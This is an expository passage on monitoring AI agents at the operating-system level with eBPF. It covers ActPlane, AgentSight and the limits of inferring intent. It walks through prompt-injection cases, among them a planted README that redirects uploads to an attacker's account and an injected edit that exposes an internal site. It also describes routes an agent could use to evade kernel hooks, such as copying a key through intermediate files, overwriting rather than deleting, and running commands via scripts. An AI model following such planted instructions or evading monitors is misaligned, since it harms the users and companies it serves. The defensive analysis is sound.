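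An agent can do serious damage without changing anything on its own machine. Suppose it manages a customer database on another server. Whether it looks up one customer's address or deletes every customer record, the query appears on the agent's machine as a `write` to a connection on the database's port, followed by a `read` of the reply. The deletion may be the shorter message, since `DELETE FROM customers` has 21 characters.

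The same problem arises with remote tools and web services. If the harness asks a tool on another company's server to cancel an order, the cancellation happens under that server's kernel, and the agent's machine records only the request's traffic. An email sent through a web service is likewise recorded as an encrypted upload to the service's address, with no field for the recipient or the text. Programs also often keep one connection open for many requests, so a hook on `connect` runs once rather than for each request.

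Moving the database to the agent's machine helps only partly, because the database server, a separate process, usually writes the files. The server normally starts before the agent and does not descend from the harness, so a rule limited to the agent's process tree would not apply to it. Extending the rule to the server would also affect everyone else who uses the database. SQLite, by contrast, is a library that runs inside the program using it, so the agent's own process writes the database file. Even then, the event includes the file's path and a byte count, but not which rows changed.

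Zheng and colleagues ran into these limits when they tested ActPlane on workplace tasks. Some harmful effects occurred inside service containers, as database changes or as uploads through WebDAV, a protocol for managing files over the web. ActPlane had rules for the intended operations, but the agent reached the same results by routes that ActPlane's hooks did not cover. In other cases the harm was a message that left nothing for the operating system to check. They suggest detecting the service changes with hooks that interpret individual protocols, but consider harmful messages outside ActPlane's scope.

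Sistla and colleagues tried a cruder, stricter policy that blocks connections to database services such as PostgreSQL and operations on known database files. This prevents the deletion, but also the address lookup. The database can tell the two apart because it receives the query in readable form. Giving the agent a database account with permission to read but not delete would stop the deletion without interpreting network traffic.

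### The upload, call by call

The byte counts recorded for the two website uploads can differ slightly. The hijacked README contains an extra comment, so reading it returns more bytes, and the stranger's account name may be longer or shorter than the company's. A monitor with earlier measurements could detect that the files had changed. But people edit READMEs and settings for many reasons, and a monitor can't tell from the size of a change what the new text says. The table assumes that the harness uses built-in tools to read the README and edit the settings file.

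| Call | In the record | Needed to judge the call |
|---|---|---|
| `openat` and `read` on the README | The harness process, the path, read access, bytes returned | Whether the text contains an instruction, and who wrote it |
| `openat` and `write` on the settings file | The harness process, the path, write access, bytes written | The account name in the new text, and the account the employee had in mind |
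| `execve` of the shell | The program, the command `python3 publish.py`, the user, the harness as parent | Which tool call started the shell, and what led the model to make it |
| `execve` of Python | The program, the script's name, the user, the shell as parent | What the script does, and whether anyone has altered it |
| `openat` and `read` on the key file | The Python process, the path, read access, bytes returned | Whether publishing requires the key, and where the script will send data with it |
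| `openat` and `read` on the web pages | The Python process, the paths, read access, bytes returned | What the pages contain, and who may receive them |
| `connect` to the storage host | The Python process, the IP address, port 443 | Which account will receive the upload, and who controls it |
| `write` to the connection | The Python process, the connection, the number of encrypted bytes | The account name and files in the request, and whether the employee authorised sending those files there |

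## Why identical events can serve different purposes

The two website uploads run the same programs, open the same files and contact the same host, but the employee authorised only one of them. People often call the missing information the agent's intent, but only one of that word's several meanings determines whether the upload was allowed.

### Three meanings of intent

Intent can mean the user's request, here to publish the company's website. It can also mean the agent's stated reason, such as "updating the account because the README says it has changed". Or it can mean the aim that drives the model, which researchers can only infer.

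A security decision depends mainly on what the user asked for. In the hijacked upload, the agent's stated reason may be accurate, since it did change the account after reading the README, and it may only have been trying to publish the website. The upload is still a theft, because the employee wanted the pages to go to the company's account. If a model with a hidden aim uploads the right pages to the right place, it has done nothing unauthorised. Its developers would want to know about that aim, since it affects what the model may do next, but they don't need to know it to judge this upload.

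Many other actions depend on the request in the same way. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting emails, which may be appropriate or not depending on the goal, the emails' content and whether the address is for work or personal use. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, considers a tool that sends money. A payment made with it can be a proper refund in one task and theft in another, where the user only wanted a summary of an inbox. A fixed list of permitted tools has to allow both payments or forbid both. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) addresses this by storing a separate policy for each combination of function and user intent.

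The user's request isn't always enough to show that an action is secure, because an employee could ask an agent to send a colleague's salary records to a friend. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) therefore sets four conditions for a secure action: the agent is pursuing an objective the user authorised, the action serves that objective, the instructions behind it come from an authenticated source, and data moves only where permissions allow. The hijacked upload violated the last two, because the instruction to change the account came from a stranger and the pages went to someone with no right to them.

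Under one definition, security is a relation between an action and its context. Deleting the file with ID 13, for example, may be clean-up or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and why. This definition divides context into six parts, and kernel events contain only fragments of most of them.

| Part of the context | In the website example | What kernel events contain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Publish the website" | Nothing, because the text stays in the harness |
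| Earlier actions and their results | The tool calls and the text of the README | The file, process and network operations, without the text |
| Memory kept between tasks | Any saved notes about the company's account | Reads and writes of the file that holds the notes |
| State of the environment | The files, the settings and the storage accounts | Operations on local files, but not who owns an account |
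| Authenticated sources | The employee, who has logged in | The user number of each process, but not who wrote the README |
| Permissions | Who may use which resource | Local file permissions, but not the storage provider's rules |

The harness has more of this information than the kernel, but it may not have all of it. For example, the employee's computer may not show who owns a storage account. Siu and colleagues also want to know which of the agent's inputs led to each action. They define an ideal function that returns the answer, but acknowledge that in practice someone must infer it from the workings of a neural network.

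Siu and colleagues claim that, in examples like the file deletion, a defence can separate attacks from legitimate cases only by checking all four conditions against the full context. Some tasks need less than that, such as stopping the theft, which a proxy could do by checking account names without identifying who wrote the README.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues for checking the same four conditions at every step, because one bad step can corrupt later ones that look harmless on their own. In the hijacked upload, the damage begins when the agent changes the settings file. The agent then runs `publish.py`, just as the employee asked.

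### The confused deputy

A program can do harm with authority it legitimately holds. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, recorded statistics about the language features people used. To save these statistics, the compiler needed permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records, and the staff granted it.

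Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to the file's directory, then allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

The operating system had applied its rule correctly, but the compiler had authority from two sources and could not specify which one it was using when it asked to open a file. Its licence was for the statistics, and the user's permissions were for the debugging output. Hardy writes that the compiler "had no way of expressing these intents".

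Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

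An agent that follows a planted instruction is in a similar position to the compiler. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that the uncertainty in the traditional case is over whom the deputy is serving, whereas with an agent it is over what the person it serves intended.

This makes Hardy's solution harder to apply inside the agent. The compiler's code always identified which file name was for debugging, whereas a model receives the employee's words and the README's in one stream. The storage provider could still issue a credential that works only for uploads to the company's account, so the hijacked upload would fail regardless of the README's instructions. Whoever issued the credential would decide where uploads may go, and would have to make a new one for each customer account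 the agent may use.

### The semantic gap

Engineers call the difference between low-level events and their meaning a semantic gap. Researchers were using the term for virtual machines by 2001. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs a complete operating system on a real computer. Security software can run underneath that operating system, where an intruder who takes over the virtual machine cannot switch it off. But there it receives operations on disk blocks, without the operating system's information about files and users. To check whether an intruder has changed a file, the software must first work out which blocks belong to that file.

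That work is mostly translation. The blocks contain the file, and many operating systems share file-system formats, so a program that understands the format can reconstruct the file. Translation becomes much harder, and perhaps impossible, if the intruder has altered the operating system.

Zheng and colleagues applied the term to agents when they introduced AgentSight, describing a gap between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level system actions. In one of their examples, a planted instruction makes an agent insert a backdoor, a hidden way into a program, while reorganising code. A monitor of tool calls records that a script ran successfully, and a kernel monitor records that a shell wrote to a file. Neither record shows that the agent departed from its task.

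This gap is harder to close than the one in virtual machines. eBPF can already report files and processes without reconstructing them from disk blocks. But the five system calls never contained the employee's request, so no file format can be used to recover it from them, and it has to come from another source.

AgentSight therefore also captures the agent's exchanges with its model. Zheng and colleagues treat these exchanges as a record of intent, but the exchanges mix the user's request with the model's replies and any text the agent has read. In the hijacked upload, that text includes the attacker's comment, so someone still has to decide which parts of the record had the authority to instruct the agent.

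### The argument for a limit

The case against judging intent from kernel events alone takes three steps.

1. The verdict on an operation depends only on the events, the stored state and a fixed policy.
2. Two sessions can match in all of these while one is authorised and the other is not.
3. The policy therefore gives both sessions the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.

The first step follows from the two functions introduced earlier, `f` for decisions and `g` for updates to the state. If both sessions begin with the same maps and their first events match, `f` returns the same decision for both and `g` produces the same new state. The maps are therefore still identical when the second events arrive, and the same reasoning applies to each matching pair of events until the sessions end. A longer history or a larger map makes no difference as long as its contents are the same in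 both sessions.

Choosing at random doesn't help either. Suppose the monitor refuses a particular upload with probability *q*. It then wrongly refuses the authorised upload with probability *q* and wrongly allows the theft with probability 1 − *q*. These error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

The original pair of uploads doesn't quite illustrate the second step, because only the hijacked README contains the extra comment. Suppose instead that both READMEs contain a note saying that the publishing account is now `staffsite-2`. In one session, a colleague responsible for the website opened that account for the company and wrote the note. In the other, an attacker opened the account and wrote the note. In both sessions, the employee makes the same request, the agent reads the same bytes and enters the same account name, and the script uploads the same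 pages.

Apart from timing and encryption keys, which vary between any two runs, nothing on the computer has to differ between the two sessions. They differ in who owns the account and who wrote the note. An administrator could put a list of the company's accounts in an eBPF map, and a proxy could supply the account name from each upload. The policy could then tell the sessions apart, but only because their stored state would no longer match. The list would contain `staffsite-2` in the authorised session but not in the other.

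A harmful edit to a permitted file doesn't need a second account. Suppose the employee asks the agent to repair the staff website's login page, and the agent may edit every file in the website's folder. The correct repair puts `readers = "staff"` in `access.py`. A planted instruction makes the agent write `readers = "world"` instead, which opens the internal website to everyone. Both edits use the same path and access mode, and they write the same number of bytes because both words have five letters.

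Sistla and colleagues call this kind of attack semantic. In their tests of Tether, at least a fifth of the runs in each of two collections could be understood only by inspecting content. Reading `access.py` would expose the change, but `world` would be the correct setting if the employee had asked the agent to make the website public.

### Differences that have nothing to do with authorisation

Real sessions rarely match this closely. They differ in byte counts, timing and the order of operations, and a detailed enough monitor can usually tell one run from another. However, the monitor can use a difference only if that difference is connected with authorisation.

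A change in the README's size is a poor sign of an attack, since people also edit the file for innocent reasons. An attacker could also keep the size the same by replacing some text with a comment of equal length.

Some attacks differ from legitimate work in ways a rule can detect. In AgentSight's injection test, the stolen file was `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts. The agent's task, building a small project, didn't require sending that file anywhere, so a rule against sending it would stop the attack without affecting the task. The argument that identical events can serve different purposes applies only to attacks that use the same operations as legitimate work. An attacker who knows the rules has good reason to design such an attack, though the files and services the agent can use may not allow it.

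### Why statistics produce mostly false alarms

A monitor could also estimate how likely a session is to be harmful and raise an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Even if it performs better than chance, most of its alarms can be false because harmful sessions are rare.

Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, and that the detector raises an alarm in 90% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, though the 5% is close to the share of harmless runs that Tether stopped. In 100,000 sessions, the results would be as follows.

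| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

`P(harmful | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018`

Only about 1.8% of the alarms are real, and catching every harmful session would raise this to just 2.0%. Reducing false alarms works much better, but for half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless sessions.

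In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson did a similar calculation for a small computer installation. He assumed a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. With a perfect detection rate and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of alarms would be real. A detection rate of 70% would lower this only to 58%. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector missed nothing.

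Studies of power stations and paper mills also suggested to Axelsson that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half its alarms were false. He found no comparable experiments on computer intrusions, so this part of his argument depended on evidence from other industries. When a kernel monitor blocks operations, each false alarm also interrupts someone's work.

Frequent checks make it harder to keep the false-alarm rate low across a whole session. If a detector gave a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000, and the errors were independent, about 5% of harmless sessions as long as AgentSight's 521-event test would contain at least one false alarm, which is the session-level rate in the example.

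None of this helps with two sessions that match exactly, because the detector gives them the same score. If 1 in 1,000 such sessions is harmful, the company can only choose the less harmful mistake. Refusing them all makes sense if a theft does more than 999 times as much harm as a wrongly refused task. That may be true for a database of medical records, but refusing every such session would be hard to justify for a staff website.

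### Reading the content

A decrypting proxy can compare an account name with a list or search an upload for a known password, so it can distinguish some cases that look the same in system calls.

Other content has to be interpreted. A detector that treated every instruction in a README as an attack would stop agents from following ordinary setup guides. Siu and colleagues criticise definitions of prompt injection that leave out who wrote an instruction and whether it serves the user's objective. The note about `staffsite-2` is identical in both sessions of the matching pair of uploads, so reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal which session was the theft.

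Ordinary software has a similar problem. OpenAI and Cisco developed Shirudo, an open-source system that protects Linux servers from known vulnerabilities until administrators can install a permanent fix. An attack on one of these vulnerabilities may use the same Linux operation as a legitimate request. Blocking the operation would stop the attack but could also take the service offline.

Shirudo's developers demonstrated a way round this with Java4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used version of Java. They tested it on Elasticsearch, a search server written in Java. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, generated a shield, a protective change that checks the input to Java's Base64 decoder, which turns encoded text back into the original data. When the developers tried the exploit, the shield rejected the malicious input and Elasticsearch kept running.

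The check moved from the kernel to a place where the program handles readable input. Shirudo is based largely on eBPF, but Linuxiac reports that it can also change an application's own bytecode when eBPF isn't effective. The Java shield appears to be an example. The companies' announcement describes a single controlled test. It shows that the method can work but does not measure how often a shield would reject legitimate requests.

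Moving the check worked because Java4Shell is a software defect and code could recognise the malicious input by its form. A README note about a new publishing account involves no such defect. Even with the note's full text, a check inside the agent's harness would still need information about whether the company had authorised the change.

### Giving the kernel the task

Another approach is to add the missing information before the agent starts, for example by storing the company's account name in a map and checking each upload against it.

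Someone had to use judgement to turn "publish the website" into that account name. The kernel only enforces the result, and it does so consistently even when the result is wrong. If the company has moved to a new account and nobody has updated the map, the program will block the employee's legitimate upload every time.

Tsai and Bagdasarian propose generating, for each task, a policy that people can check. *Sapien* adopts this approach, using a language model to write the policy from the user's request. *Sapien* acknowledges that using one model to restrict another "may seem circular", but argues that the model writing the policy is much less exposed to the things that make agents go wrong. This is a reasonable reply to the README attack, provided the policy model never reads the README.

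Keeping untrusted text away from the policy model also limits the information available to it. The request "publish the website" doesn't include an account name. The model could read the name from the settings file before the agent starts, which would protect the company if the file was correct at that moment. However, the policy would then also block a genuine move to `staffsite-2`. To allow the move, the model would need to get the new name from a source that an attacker cannot write to, such as a list the company maintains or the employee's own confirmation.

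### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) formally defines the class of rules that monitors can enforce. The paper studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule, such as firewalls and most access controls in operating systems. An eBPF program that refuses operations at an LSM hook also fits this description, since Schneider treats replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as much the same as stopping the program.

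Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

1. Each run complies or fails on its own, without comparison with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

A ban on opening the key file meets all three, because opening the file is itself the violation. A rule that nobody should wait forever for a file does not, because however long someone has waited, the file may still become available. A ten-second limit turns the rule into a safety property.

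Rules about information flow fail the first condition. An upload reveals something about the key if a different key would have changed the upload, and finding that out means comparing the actual run with one that never took place. Deciding whether a README comment caused an upload raises a similar difficulty, because the answer depends on what the agent would have done without the comment.

Schneider's theorem doesn't rule out enforcing the employee's request. "Never upload to any account except the company's" is a safety property if the monitor's record of each step includes the account. Schneider allows steps to be anything from memory accesses to high-level operations in an application. Basin and colleagues (2012), who refined his result, summarise one of its requirements as being able to decide compliance from the sequence of actions. The five system calls don't include the account, so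 compliance with the upload rule can't be decided from them.

Monitors can often enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, before and after the first file read, and it blocks all messages in the second. This prevents a program from reading a secret and then sending it out, but it also forbids many harmless runs. For example, the website agent would break the rule as soon as it tried to upload a page.

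## Which written rules for agents the kernel can check

Schneider's result describes the rules a monitor could enforce in principle. Developers write their rules for agents as English sentences in `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` files, usually without system calls in mind. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub.

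*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that agents' failures to follow written rules are concentrated in rules they almost never follow, so testing a few rules reveals little about the others. The paper recommends automated checks for the least reliable kinds of rules, but only some of those checks could run in the kernel.

### Four kinds of rule

In the ActPlane paper, published in June 2026, Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 popular repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). They found 2,116 statements, 1,361 of them policies, and sorted the policies by what someone would have to examine to check them. The examples in the table come from real projects, though not all from these 64.

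| What a check must examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Don't nitpick about style when reviewing code |
| The content of files | 38% | "Never commit secrets or tokens" |
| One operation | 29% | "Never delete R2 data" |
| Earlier operations as well | 16% | Run `go test ./...` before committing |

Zarzycki found the instruction about nitpicking in 7.7% of the files with rules on code review. The kernel can't check this rule, because deciding whether a review comment is petty requires understanding the text.

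*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) quotes the rule about secrets from a public `CLAUDE.md` file. Committing a password uses the same `git commit` as committing anything else, so a secret scanner, which searches files for text that looks like a key or password, is a better tool for enforcing this rule than a kernel hook.

The rule "Never delete R2 data" comes from a project by Cloudflare, whose R2 storage service appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. ActPlane's version of the rule blocks `unlink`, the system call that deletes a file, for everything under `/data/moltbot`. The kernel can decide whether to block a deletion from that call alone. But an agent could still destroy the data by overwriting a file with nothing, which doesn't call `unlink`.

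The testing rule, from a project named cc-connect, is the earlier example of a rule that depends on stored state.

Operating-system hooks could enforce 607 of the policies, or 45% (the 29% and the 16% combined). Another 520 also have a visible effect on the system, for a total of 1,127, but checking them requires file content. The remaining 234 concern only reasoning or style.

The 607 rules are mostly about good working habits. When a model translated them for ActPlane, about 60% of the hooks it used covered starting programs and 37% covered writing to files. Less than 1% covered network operations, so hardly any of these rules would limit where the website agent could upload the company's pages.

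### What the sentences leave out

A rule can cover an operation the kernel can see without specifying exactly which operation it is, so Zheng and colleagues also sorted the 1,127 policies by where the missing details would have to come from.

In 26.4% of the policies, nearly 300, the sentence names everything needed to check it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) quotes one such policy from the instruction file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor: "NEVER use `npm run compile`". A program can compare each command with `npm run compile`.

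Another 64.2% of the policies require knowledge of the repository. For example, "Never delete R2 data" doesn't include the path to the data, so a translator has to find `/data/moltbot` elsewhere in the project. The remaining 9.4%, a little over 100, depend on the current request.

These percentages include the policies that need file content. If they also held for the 607 enforceable ones, only about 160 could be translated directly into kernel checks, or 12% of all the policies in the study.

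Even a short, specific instruction may be ambiguous. "Use pnpm" names a JavaScript package installer but doesn't specify whether alternatives are banned throughout the project or only in one folder. Sharma's ContextCov, which turns instruction files into executable checks, takes the strict reading and blocks the alternatives npm, yarn and bun everywhere. Sharma accepts that this will produce false alarms, but argues that developers can correct those by rewriting the instruction, whereas missed violations accumulate unnoticed. The argument is weaker for an inherited ActPlane rule, which the agent cannot correct.

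### "Run the tests before committing"

Many projects specify only this much. To turn it into a rule, someone first has to find out which command runs the tests, which in a Go project is usually `go test`. The cc-connect file gives the command. ActPlane's rule for that project specifies the remaining details as follows.

| Question | Answer in the rule |
|---|---|
| What counts as committing? | `git` starts with the argument `commit` |
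| What counts as running the tests? | `go` runs with the argument `test` |
| Must the tests pass? | Yes, `go test` must finish with exit code 0, which signals success |
| How recent must the run be? | Later than the last write to any file ending in `.go` |
| What happens otherwise? | ActPlane kills the process that tries to commit |

The sentence doesn't specify any of the last three. Requiring the tests to pass is a safe guess, since few developers would want a commit after a failed run. Killing the process is a matter of judgement, and another translator might have chosen a reminder instead.

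The finished rule also differs from the original instruction. In Go, `./...` means every package in the project, but an ActPlane rule can match only one argument of a command, and this rule matches `test`. So an agent could satisfy the rule by testing a single small package before committing. It could also change a data file that the tests read, and the earlier run would still count because the file doesn't end in `.go`. But correcting a typo in a Go comment would force a new run.

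Exit code 0 shows that the tests passed, but not that they still test anything. Some developers have evidently met this problem, since Zarzycki reports that 4.9% of the files with rules about writing tests prohibit weakening a test to make it pass. Checking whether an agent obeyed that rule requires comparing the contents of the old and new test files.

### "No dependency updates without approval"

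Dependencies are outside packages that a program relies on. If the project is written in JavaScript and uses npm, `package.json` lists the packages it needs, and `package-lock.json` records the exact versions.

A translator could write a rule against commands such as `npm update`, but the agent could then edit the files by hand. A rule against writing to the two files would stop both, but it would also stop the agent from changing the project's description, which is also in `package.json`. Both rules are workable, and the translator has to decide whether missing hand edits or blocking changes to the description would be worse for the project.

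The word "approval" is harder to translate. A maintainer's approval reaches the harness as text, for example in the request "update the date library". Someone has to decide whether that sentence counts as approval, and whether it extends to other packages that the new version needs. The kernel can only enforce the outcome:

1. The harness receives the request, and a person or a model decides whether it approves an update.
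2. If it doesn't, a privileged process loads a rule that blocks writes to both files. If it does, the process leaves the rule out.
3. The agent starts work under whichever rules are in place.
4. If the maintainer approves an update partway through, the process that loaded the rule has to lift it, since the agent cannot.

While the block is off, the agent can update any package, including ones nobody mentioned. A narrower exception would require checking the files' new content.

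Claude Code handles approval more simply. A developer can set an "ask" rule for a command, and the harness then waits for a person's answer before running it. Yan counts the instruction "commit and push only when asked" as fully covered by this control. The person supplies the missing judgement but is interrupted each time. An agent could avoid the question by running the command from a script, as with other tool-level checks, but a kernel rule on the two files would still apply.

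### Translating 607 rules

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model could do this translation. They gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, each of the 607 policies along with the repository it came from and a description of ActPlane's rule language. If a rule contained a syntax error, the agent could try once more.

All 607 policies compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The work took 34 minutes and cost about $17 in total, whereas the researchers estimate that a software engineer would cost roughly $11 per rule. Most policies were short, and 74% needed at most two clauses. Many had exceptions, with 214 policies using `unless`, and 28% of all policies required one event to follow another.

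A rule that compiles is valid in ActPlane's language, but it may still protect the wrong folder. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three errors a model can make when translating a rule: leaving out a clause, adding a rule that the text doesn't support, and misstating a condition. The rule for cc-connect leaves out part of the original instruction, since it accepts a test of one package. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticises existing systems for usually relying on a single model call that nobody validates. Zheng and colleagues instead had two further model agents cross-check every translation, and people reviewed 100 chosen at random. Even so, when the researchers later ran some of the translated rules, overly broad ones caused nearly all the false alarms.

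Of the 781 checks that ContextCov generated as Python code, 780 parsed without errors, but some of the violations they reported were not real. Sharma ran the checks on 12 projects, where they reported 5,435 violations. People reviewed 384 of these and found that about 83% were genuine. The reviewers did not look for violations that the checks had missed, so this figure covers only false alarms. A model wrote the instruction files from each project's existing documentation, so they may be more orderly than files that developers add to over the years.

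ContextCov analyses source code directly, so it can handle many of the content rules that ActPlane does not. It still relies on a model's judgement for 93 of its 788 checks. One of these covers a rule that forbids a component of Visual Studio Code from using another component's stored settings, and ContextCov issues only a warning when it suspects a violation.

### How reliable the percentages are

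Models also did the labelling behind the 45%, with people reviewing a sample of 100. Yan's study illustrates how model labelling can go wrong. A model identified 870 security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files, then judged whether one of Claude Code's built-in controls, such as a ban on a command, could enforce each rule without extra code. It found a match for 16.6%. Two security practitioners labelled a sample of 180 sentences without seeing the model's answers. After they resolved their disagreements under a strict standard, the estimate fell to 4.4%.

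The model's typical mistake was to match a rule to a control that could block a command, without accounting for the condition attached to that command. For example, one rule allowed `npm publish` only when the project was releasing a new version, but a ban would block the command even during a release. Yan had told the model to count doubtful cases as matches, so part of the excess was deliberate. But a model sorting Zheng and colleagues' policies could make the same mistake and file a rule under "one operation" when it also depends on something the kernel has no record of. Such errors would make the 45% too high.

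A second model may not catch classification errors. In Zarzycki's census, two of Anthropic's models agreed closely on how to classify statements, but a human reviewer who coded 60 statements before seeing the models' labels chose the same subject area only 43% to 50% of the time. The reviewer agreed with the models 82% to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description. The count of 1,361 policies is therefore probably more reliable than their division into four kinds, although one reviewer and 60 statements are thin evidence.

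A human check of 100 policies would expose frequent errors but could miss rare ones. Even if the reviewers had found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 40 of the 1,361. The definition of "enforceable" has a larger effect. Yan required an existing control to cover the whole rule, including any condition or approval, while Zheng and colleagues counted rules that kernel hooks could enforce once a translator had supplied the missing details. The 4.4% and 45% figures are therefore compatible. They also describe different sets of rules. Zheng and colleagues had a reason to define "enforceable" broadly, because their study is meant to justify a tool they built.

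The 64 repositories are also few and popular. Zarzycki counted about 6,000 projects with instruction files and found that the more popular ones were more likely to have rules on pull requests or contributions made with AI. All of these are software projects, where much of the work is running commands and editing files. An agent that answers customers' emails would have more rules about what to write and to whom.

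The share can vary widely even within coding. Zheng and colleagues looked for enforceable requirements in OctoBench, a set of 217 coding tasks with checklists for grading an agent's work. They judged that ActPlane could enforce a checklist item drawn from the user's request in only 21 of the tasks.

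## Tracking data from one event to the next

About one in six of the policies that Zheng and colleagues studied depends on earlier operations as well as the current one, and 81% of the 64 repositories contain at least one such policy. Some are about order, such as running the tests before a commit. Others are about data, such as the paper's example "Data read from .env must not reach the network", where `.env` is a file in which many projects keep their passwords.

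The `.env` rule lets the agent read the file and connect to a server, but forbids it from connecting with what it learned from the file. No single event breaks this rule, so a monitor needs a record of the read when it checks the connection. ActPlane keeps this record by attaching a short summary of past events to each process, file and network endpoint. A monitor could instead search a log at every event, but the log would grow throughout the session, and the verifier limits how much searching an eBPF program can do.

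### Labels and how they spread

The summary is a set of labels, each attached to an object to record which sources may have influenced it. Researchers call this approach information-flow control, and its basic theory dates from the 1970s.

The writer of an ActPlane policy declares its sources, which can be programs, groups of files or network endpoints. An object that matches a declaration receives the label directly, and five operations then spread the label to other objects.

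| Operation | How labels move |
|---|---|
| `fork` | The child process starts with its parent's labels |
| `exec` | The process keeps its labels and gains any that belong to the new program |
| `read` | The process gains the file's labels |
| `write` | The file gains the process's labels |
| `connect` | The process's labels reach the endpoint it contacts |

A label on an object means that information from the label's source may have reached the object through the operations ActPlane observes, but it doesn't show that any did.

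ActPlane stores each object's labels as a 64-bit number in an eBPF map, with one bit per label, so it supports at most 64 different labels. It merges two sets of labels with a bitwise OR, which sets each bit that is set in either number. The processor does this in one step, however long the history behind the labels.

Suppose the company lets its agent use the key file, but only to contact the storage provider. In ActPlane's language, the rule would look roughly like this:

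```
source KEY = file "/home/staff/storage.key"
rule key-to-provider-only:
  block connect endpoint "*" if KEY unless target "203.0.113.7"
```

A hijacked agent tries to evade the rule by copying the key into `notes.txt` and having a different program send the copy to another address. In the table, the left bit stands for KEY and the right bit for AGENT, a label that marks the harness and its descendants.

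| Event | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harness starts `cp`, a copying program | Copy of 01 | `cp` has 01 |
| `cp` reads the key file, which has 10 | 01 OR 10 | `cp` has 11 |
| `cp` writes `notes.txt`, which has 00 | 00 OR 11 | `notes.txt` has 11 |
| The harness starts Python | Copy of 01 | Python has 01 |
| Python reads `notes.txt` | 01 OR 11 | Python has 11 |
| Python tries to connect to the other address | The KEY bit is set | ActPlane refuses |

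The label reached Python through `notes.txt`, even though Python never opened the key file and doesn't descend from `cp`. The label would still have reached Python through any number of intermediate files.

By default, operations can add labels to an object but never remove them, so an agent can't get rid of a label by passing the data through more programs. ActPlane also labels whole objects, whereas some older systems follow individual bytes. Labelling whole objects adds much less overhead, but if one byte from the key file is written to a log, the entire log gets the label.

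### Rules about order

Rules about order need a different kind of memory, which ActPlane calls a gate. The earlier cc-connect rule, which allows a commit only after the tests pass, uses a gate that is either open or closed. A session might go as follows.

| Event | Gate afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent edits `server.go` | Closed |
| `go test` finishes with exit code 1, which signals failure | Closed |
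| The agent edits `server.go` again | Closed |
| `go test` finishes with exit code 0 | Open |
| The agent corrects a comment in `client.go` | Closed |
| The agent tries to commit | Closed, so ActPlane kills the process |

Before opening the gate, ActPlane waits for the test command to end normally and reads its exit code from a hook in the kernel's scheduler, the component that decides which process runs next.

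The edits close the gate because the rule contains `since`. Without it, a gate stays open once it has opened, so one successful test would permit every commit for the rest of the session.

A rule can also depend on a process's ancestry. Agents often hand part of a task to a sub-agent, and a policy may let each sub-agent write only to its own directory. ActPlane checks this by looking for a particular program among the process's ancestors.

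These rules can rarely be used without adapting them first. Zheng and colleagues found that 95% of policies that depend on earlier events require knowledge of the project or the current task, compared with 58% of policies about file content.

### Rules that can only become stricter

Sub-agents also raise the question of who may add rules. A main agent may want to confine a helper more tightly than itself, but it shouldn't be able to free the helper from the company's rules. ActPlane therefore divides processes into policy domains, each covering one process and its descendants. A domain's policy follows a simple formula:

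`policy(child) = policy(parent) + rules added in the child`

Suppose the company's rule restricts use of the key file. The website agent's domain inherits that rule and adds a ban on writing outside the website's folder. A helper that resizes photographs inherits both restrictions and adds a ban on writing outside the images folder. The helper's added ban doesn't affect the main agent or any other helper.

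The kernel holds an entry for each domain with its parent, inherited rules and inherited labels. The in-kernel checker compares each proposed change with the domain's entry. It also rejects a new source that would assign a label exempted by an inherited rule.

Sometimes a label has to be cleared, for example after a program has removed the passwords from a report. Security researchers call this declassification. In ActPlane, only the author of a rule can clear its labels, and only within the author's own domain and the domains below it. The website agent could therefore clear a label it had created for a helper, but not the company's KEY label.

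### Running a command before deciding on it

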